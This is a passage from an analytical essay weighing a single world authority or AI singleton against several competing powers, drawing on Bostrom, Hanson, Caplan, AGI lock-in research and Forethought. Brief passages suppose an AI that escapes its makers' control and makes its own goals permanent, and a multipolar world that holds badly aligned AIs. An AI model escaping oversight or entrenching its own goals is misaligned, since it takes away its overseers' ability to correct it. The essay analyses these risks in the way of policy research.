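North Korea suggests that the dilemma is less severe than Caplan thought. Power passed from father to son there in 1994 and again in 2011, even though South Korea had become far richer. A regime that can survive next to such a successful neighbour should survive more easily without one. People under a world government could still compare it with the past, unless it controlled what they knew of history.

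Caplan's argument applies less well to a democratic world government. Elections would give it a routine way to replace its leaders, but they would also let voters choose a party that wanted to break it up.

### How AI could make an authority permanent

Bostrom thought that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls such stability "a tall order", because a regime would have to eliminate political and social change as well as outside competition and internal resistance. Even a regime that used cameras to find rebels couldn't use them to stop its own leaders from changing their minds.

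Advanced AI might solve that problem by taking over from leaders who die or change. The result would be lock-in, in which institutions or values become fixed for a very long time. The idea was fairly rough at first. Holden Karnofsky thought AI could lead to societies that stayed stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed this claim among the weakest parts of his case. He called his account "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that its support included informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

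Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman argued more fully in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would first need a way to preserve the goals. Because people can always dispute what a written constitution means, the founders could also store AI systems that understood their intentions, or even digital copies of their own minds. Later officials could run them and ask how to apply the rules to a new case.

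The institution would also have to protect the stored minds from damage. Computers protect data by keeping several copies and correcting any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit, a single 0 or 1, has a small probability *p* of flipping between checks, say 1 in 1,000. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip, which has a probability of about 3*p*², or 3 in a million. With five copies, the probability of a wrong majority is about 10*p*³, or 1 in 100 million. More copies make errors even rarer, as long as the same accident can't damage most of them at once.

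Finally, the institution would need loyal enforcers. A human dictator depends on soldiers who may join a coup, but AI soldiers and police that shared the institution's goals would have no reason to join one. The institution could also compare working AI systems with the stored originals and replace any whose goals had changed.

The argument depends on demanding conditions. The founders must be able to give AGI the goals they intend, and the institution must be able to defeat every opponent and survive natural disasters, for instance by keeping copies in many places. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that such an institution was technically feasible, but they did not argue that anyone would choose to build one.

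Developers can't yet meet the condition about goals, and if they got the goals wrong, error correction would preserve the mistake as reliably as everything else. A machine that escaped its makers' control might still use the same methods to make its own goals permanent. It would have to build successors that shared its goals, which is the same problem its makers had failed to solve.

### Hanson on decay

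Robin Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, points out that many large systems decay. As programmers add features to old software, once-separate parts come to depend on each other. Each change then requires more changes elsewhere, until it is cheaper to write a new program. Laws become similarly tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms produce fewer new ideas. Hanson left open whether a world government would decay too, and asked whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent this.

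Decay might do more to worsen a world government than to end it. Users abandon old software because they can replace it, but a world government would have no competitor ready to take over. Hanson himself cites research finding that a firm's risk of dying does not depend on its age, even though older firms grow more slowly. A government that barely worked might still keep the world united for centuries, until it could no longer put down a serious revolt.

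Hanson also argued that weaker outside competition leaves politicians freer to fight each other and to use their power for private gain. It leaves governments freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves, too. Infighting would tend to shorten an authority's life, while entrenchment would tend to lengthen it.

After Rome destroyed Carthage, its greatest rival, in 146 BC, Roman politics became increasingly violent, which the historian Sallust blamed on the loss of a feared enemy. Civil wars eventually ended the republic, but emperors then ruled the Mediterranean for centuries. A world authority might likewise go through several civil wars and changes of government without the world dividing permanently. Modern weapons make this less certain, since a faction that seized enough of them could set up an independent state.

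### Can an AI stay the same and still govern?

An AI government might have fewer factions, but it would face a conflict between stability and learning. It would become less and less suited to the world it governed if it never changed, but its goals might change if it learned from experience. Suppose its founders told it to protect all people, and a thousand years later somebody created digital minds. It would have to decide whether these minds were people. It could ask its stored copies of the founders, but they would need to learn a great deal about the new world before they could answer sensibly, and their values might change as they learned.

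A defender of lock-in could reply that the authority can limit this risk. It could teach many copies of the founders, each in a different way, and act only on answers that nearly all of them give. That would work when the founders' values give a clear answer. Otherwise the copies would disagree, and the authority would have to leave the matter undecided or let some of its values develop.

Distance in space would delay an authority's corrections to an AI's goals as well as its response to a revolt. Colonies around other stars would have to check their own goals for changes, and one whose goals changed might become a rival before anyone else noticed. An authority could avoid this danger by keeping everyone inside the solar system, where signals take hours instead of years. It would then have to stop every attempt to leave, because a single escape could create a rival.

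## Would one authority be better or worse than several powers?

A good world authority could end wars and arms races that separate states may never manage to stop, but a bad one would leave nobody outside it to resist, take in refugees or show that life could be better. A single authority therefore looks most useful against dangers that could destroy everyone, and least useful where people can learn from one another's mistakes. One compromise is an authority that handles only a few extreme dangers, but nobody knows whether it would stay that limited.

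### Ending the races

Bostrom listed several problems that a good singleton could solve but many independent powers might not. One is arms races. If an authority punishes states for building weapons, each state is better off not building them. The savings would be large even if no war was coming. Jebari and Adler put world military spending at $2.4 trillion in 2023.

Another is a race for resources in space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who spread from star to star. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, only the colonists who keep moving as fast as possible stay near the frontier. Those who stop to enjoy what they have fall behind and find the next stars taken. Bostrom worried that such a race would burn up resources that could have supported a great many good lives.

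The effect of competition between colonies depends on the number of generations. If one colony in a hundred cared only about speed, and such colonies started twice as many new colonies per generation as the others, they would make up 7 percent of all colonies after three generations and 91 percent after ten. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so competition continues over many generations. If settlers travelled very long distances instead, there would be few generations, and competition might favour different strategies.

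Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), a blog, framed the question as a contest between "Eudaimonians", who fill star systems with happy people, and "Locusts", who only want to spread. Patient Eudaimonians might be at only a small disadvantage, since they could expand at nearly full speed and build happy societies behind the frontier later. An authority that registered and defended claims to stars might be enough to prevent the contest without a full world government, provided it existed before the first ships left.

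Bostrom also hoped that a singleton could prevent extreme inequality. If one country or company gains a decisive lead, it may take most of the world's resources and form a singleton itself. An authority that many countries set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. This may be the best reason to start designing a singleton for someone who expects one to form whatever happens.

### A black ball in the urn

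In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but can't put them back. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributed to luck. Nuclear weapons, for example, require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery.

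The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as 15 percent of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom considered the hypothesis an open question but thought it unreasonable to be confident it was false.

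He argued that a vulnerable world would need two new capacities to be safe in general. The first is preventive policing, which would let each state stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. The second is strong global governance, under which states would cooperate reliably even when their vital security interests discouraged it.

The policing would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom found it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people, and police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss at least eight. He described a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones and AI systems watch for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world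 output.

Countries could each run such a system themselves, but one that refused would endanger all the others. If each of 193 countries independently had a 99 percent chance of running it properly, the chance that all of them did would be only 14 percent. A global authority could compel the reluctant ones. It could also restrain governments from using a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, which domestic policing can't do.

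Bostrom argued against waiting for a black ball to appear before building a surveillance system, because the system would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days. He suggested that the world could build it early and keep it mostly switched off. He admitted that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a machine for control that a future tyrant could turn on. As a partial safeguard, the system could require approval from several independent bodies for each use and show officials only what they needed to see.

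Robin Hanson answered in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018) that he had yet to see any data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that AK-47 rifles and nuclear weapons could in theory kill about the same number of people per dollar, and that heavier weapons needed large support teams. Hanson also warned against basing policy on extreme but unlikely cases, since some are reasons for less government and others for more.

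Hanson's reply is a good reason not to assume the danger has been growing. But the hypothesis concerns future inventions, and past weapons are a poor guide to those. He also wrote before AI models could find serious flaws in widely used software, a skill that may let a few people do what once took a large team.

### Would extinction become less likely?

Jebari and Adler expected a world system of governance to reduce most of the extinction risks that researchers have identified, largely by ending the rivalry between great powers. They thought only a war between such powers would involve enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity's survival.

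Rivalry also makes governments careless. The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Poor cooperation is dangerous too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded tests and protective equipment, and some spread false claims about foreign vaccines. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that without trust between countries, even a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction, because whoever could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one toward it.

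Jebari and Adler acknowledged that the size of the reduction is hard to predict. One reader of the LessWrong post *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments* doubted that it would be large, because a world government might turn wars between states into civil wars, and existing governments already mishandle storms and earthquakes.

Another commenter replied that many countries manage their forests decently, while fishing fleets have devastated the oceans that countries share. The comparison is imperfect because fish move, while a government can make one company responsible for a fixed plot of trees. Civil war is the more serious objection. Rebels in a disarmed world would start with few powerful weapons, but they might capture the authority's.

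### Who corrects the only government?

The first disadvantage Bostrom lists is that a singleton might turn out to be a bad one. States can turn bad too, but other states limit the damage. A country with a ruinous economic system falls behind its rivals, which may invade or intervene. Its people can emigrate, it can adopt inventions from abroad, and its reformers can point to better-run neighbours. About three million East Germans left for the West before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who stayed could still compare the two countries.

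The main danger of a single world government is that it may stay bad, rather than that it is more likely to turn bad. Suppose a good government has a 10 percent chance of turning bad in any century. If a bad government with rivals has a 50 percent chance of recovering each century, governments with rivals will be bad 17 percent of the time in the long run (10/60). If the chance of recovery without rivals is only 1 percent, the figure is 91 percent (10/11). Rivals may even make governments turn bad more often, because rulers can use a foreign threat to justify repression.

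The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* similarly argues that people can "vote with their feet" against a national government by leaving, but could not leave a world government. It also predicts that voters would know even less about a world government than they do about national ones.

Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could choose to keep a variety of societies within it. People could then move to escape local laws, and governments could copy one another's successes. But people couldn't escape the singleton's own laws, and a bad singleton might not want to preserve the variety. Bostrom added that an extra layer of government may be slow and wasteful, and that people who think everything they do is recorded may become cautious and conventional.

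The sociologist James Hughes, in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, thought people who dwell on such dangers are biased toward the visible harms governments do. He argued that even Stalin's worst excesses affected the average person less than having no government would. That is a reasonable defence of government in general, but the alternative to a singleton is about two hundred national governments rather than none.

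### Hanson's fear of civilisational suicide

A single government might also destroy the civilisation it rules. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagined a person whose mood changes every month and who will die in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A government that hopes to last for millions of years needs a far longer run of good judgment. Hanson meant suicide to include any broken thinking that ends in disaster, as well as deliberate destruction. If one of many powers destroys itself, others take over its place and resources.

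Overcoming Bias readers replied that governments have ways to slow down rash decisions. A passing mood can't easily control an elected legislature, because the mood would have to last through several years of elections. One reader applied the suicide rate for individuals, 13.42 per 100,000 people a year, to a world government. At that rate, the government would have a 98.7 percent chance of surviving a century but only a 26 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. The rate for individuals isn't evidence about governments, but the calculation shows that even a tiny constant risk adds up over time.

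Another reader pointed out that the United States and Russia could already do enormous damage to everyone, and that a world government could disarm them. If each power had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a war that killed everybody, the risk over a thousand years would be 10 percent with one such power and 59 percent with nine. Competition protects humanity from failures that stay inside one country, such as bad laws or a collapsing economy, but having more powers increases the danger when any one of them can destroy the rest.

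Hanson later became more worried about a world government that worked well. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he considered futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies to reach them. He thought existing forms of government were too incompetent to run the world for long, but that futarchy might succeed. If its goal were to preserve itself and keep residents content, it might block every rival while humanity lived comfortably but shrank toward extinction.

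He also feared that a world government would forbid people to settle other stars. His work therefore supports both sides, explaining why uncoordinated settlers might waste the resources of space and why a government able to coordinate them might never let them leave. AI makes his concern about competence more pressing, because it could remove the inefficiency that has so far helped keep governments from growing too large.

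### Living with several AI powers

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* (Duettmann, 2025) argues that people have examined the dangers of several AI powers much more closely than those of one. If one organisation held supreme power, ruthless people would compete to lead it, and attackers would have a single target. Fewer independent testers would check its AI for deception. Rivals who expected an organisation to take over might also attack it before it could.

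Duettmann, whose Foresight Institute funds work on decentralised AI, also claimed that unipolar rule has historically been associated with totalitarianism and even genocide. That evidence is weaker, because no world authority has ever existed, so her claim must rest on individual states and empires. She accepted that several powers could spread dangerous weapons, try to overthrow one another and fail to solve shared problems, and she didn't conclude that they would necessarily be better.

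War is the most urgent danger. Duettmann hoped that AI agents could help people and states find partners, negotiate and enforce agreements. If the agents' code was partly open, each side could test in advance whether the other would keep an agreement. Nobody can yet read a model's future behaviour from its weights, so this remedy is still a research goal. She also recommended computer systems like the seL4 microkernel, the core of a highly secure operating system, in which separate parts each have only the access they need. An attacker who breaks into one part can't easily reach the others. This would help against cyberattacks but not against an engineered pandemic.

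Several AIs would also give people more than one chance to get an AI's goals right. One commenter on Duettmann's post noted that having several advanced AIs makes it more likely both that at least one is well aligned and that at least one is badly aligned. With five independent AIs, each with a 70 percent chance of having good goals, there is a 99.8 percent chance that at least one is good and an 83 percent chance that at least one is bad. Several AIs are therefore safer if the good ones can contain the bad ones, and more dangerous if one bad AI can do irreparable harm. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* adds that developers in a multipolar world could learn from and correct mistakes, while a singleton AI's goals would have to be right the first time.

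Competition might also wear away what people value, even without a war. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge (2026) asked whether human values could survive among many competing AIs. If two societies started with equal wealth, and one grew at 10 percent a year while the other grew at 9 percent because it spent more on art and leisure, the slower one would have 29 percent of their combined wealth after a century but only 1 percent after five centuries.

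A small handicap thus leaves time to reach an agreement, though every society would have to keep that agreement. Some values, such as honesty and curiosity, may need no protection because they can make a group more productive. Leisure is harder to defend on those grounds, but a singleton could protect it by changing which traits succeed, as Bostrom proposed.

People could also lose influence gradually. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work and the fighting, a government that lets it make decisions quickly may outcompete one that waits for people to deliberate. Duettmann proposes building specialised AI tools that support human experts instead of general agents that replace them. But a state that expected general agents to give it an advantage would still be tempted to build them.

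A world authority could forbid this, but it would also need its citizens less than any previous government did, because it would have no foreign enemy to fight and its AI could run the economy. People could therefore gradually lose influence under a singleton too, and they would have fewer places to show that another arrangement was possible.

### Could an authority do only a few things?

The vulnerable world hypothesis supports only a narrow set of powers for a global authority. Bostrom wanted the world to be able to prevent great-power wars, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control black-ball technologies. None of this requires common schools, taxes or trade rules. He noted that, for the hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose safety measures in an emergency would be enough. People might still have strong reasons to reject that arrangement, including its lack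 of legitimacy.

One reader of the LessWrong post suggested an authority that dealt only with threats to human survival and left countries otherwise independent. His model was the medieval Catholic Church, which collected tithes in kingdoms that were often at war. The authority would make dangerous research visible everywhere, so that other countries could help stop a violator. But the Church couldn't reliably stop kings from fighting. An authority that weak might fail to stop a determined great power, and one strong enough to succeed could use its strength for other purposes.

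Federal designs are meant to solve this by dividing control. Jebari and Adler describe a proposal by Deudney that would require several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons. Requiring more authorities to agree makes abuse less likely, but it also makes necessary action less likely. In the invented example below, each authority has a 10 percent chance of supporting an abuse of power and a 90 percent chance of supporting a necessary action.

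| Who must agree | Chance of abuse | Chance of acting when necessary |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 10% | 90% |
| All three authorities | 0.1% | 73% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97% |

Requiring two of the three is better in both respects than relying on one. But the figures hold only if the authorities make mistakes independently. If one ideology spread through all three, or they all relied on the same AI for advice, dividing control would help much less.

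### Who would vote in an AGI project?

For the scenario in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government, Forethought prefers a project led by governments, because a company's AGI might obey the chief executive or a small group of shareholders. It also wants several governments to share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. Forethought describes these recommendations as weakly held, and other factors might outweigh them because it considers only this scenario.

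The members would be democracies rather than all countries. Forethought doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and thinks that pushing for one might lead the United States to go ahead alone. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

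The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Forethought expects people to design a better government once they have had time to think and AGI to help them. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began in 1964 under an interim agreement, which its members later replaced with a permanent one. But Intelsat never had power over its members' armies, whereas an AGI project might become so powerful that nobody could make its leaders give up control on the agreed date.

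Each country would have a fixed number of votes, and some would have more than others. If votes followed population, a country could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens or using robots to raise many children. If every country had one vote, a person in any of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times the voting power of a person in the United States. Fixed votes avoid both problems, but they could become very unfair as populations changed.

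The strongest objection is that most of humanity would live under a government they couldn't elect. If the coalition represented 800 million people, nine tenths of the world's population would have no vote. Forethought replies that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters means representing 100 million times as many people, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion means representing only about ten times as many. It adds that neither arrangement would represent future people, animals or digital minds, who might greatly outnumber everyone alive.

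This reply makes sense if the purpose of voting is to include a wide range of moral views. It is much less convincing if people have a right to a say over those who rule them, because the right of the excluded seven billion is no weaker when others can vote. A coalition of rich democracies might also share many blind spots.

Forethought proposes offering outsiders major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, partly to discourage them from stealing the model or attacking the project. The benefits could begin early, but the assurances face the usual commitment problem, since the project could break them later. Outsiders would find a real veto over the use of force against them more believable, but Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries formal power.

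### What do the two sides disagree about?

People disagree about how large a danger only a global authority could stop, how likely such an authority is to become a tyranny, and whether a limited one would stay limited. The LessWrong post proposed comparing the reduction in existential risk with the added risk of tyranny. The table makes this comparison with invented numbers, treating a good future as worth 1 and extinction as worth 0. It shows the highest chance of permanent tyranny at which one authority would still be the better choice.

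| Extinction risk with several powers | Extinction risk with one authority | Limit if tyranny is as bad as extinction | Limit if tyranny is half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 16% | 32% |
| 6% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

In the first row, for example, several powers have an expected value of 0.80. One authority has an expected value of 0.95 times its chance of avoiding tyranny, so it is better if its chance of tyranny is below about 16 percent. The limits would be somewhat higher if several powers could also end in lasting tyranny.

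Caplan guessed that there would be a 25 percent chance of a lasting totalitarian government if the number of countries fell to one, which lies between the two limits in the first row. Someone who accepted all these numbers would still have to decide how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. Caplan warned on Econlib in 2008 that uniting against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats themselves, though he had never lost sleep over it.

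The LessWrong post was somewhat more hopeful about tyranny. Based on an informal reading of history, it concluded that dictatorships are not very stable, and that governments are most likely to get worse just after a violent or dramatic change and unlikely to get much worse after the first few generations of leaders. If this is right, an authority built slowly in peacetime would be much safer than one that emerged from a war. But the nearest precedents for a government without outside rivals are isolated societies such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, and none was a large, modern democracy.

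The evidence is mixed on whether authorities given limited powers stay limited. The Montreal Protocol has kept to chemicals that damage the atmosphere for almost forty years, but it has no forces of its own. The American federal government also began with a short list of powers, but it could enforce its laws. Its spending grew from about 2 percent of national output in 1913 to more than 20 percent today, mostly through wars and programmes that voters wanted. A world authority with the only effective weapons could grow in the same way, and its members would no longer be able to leave.
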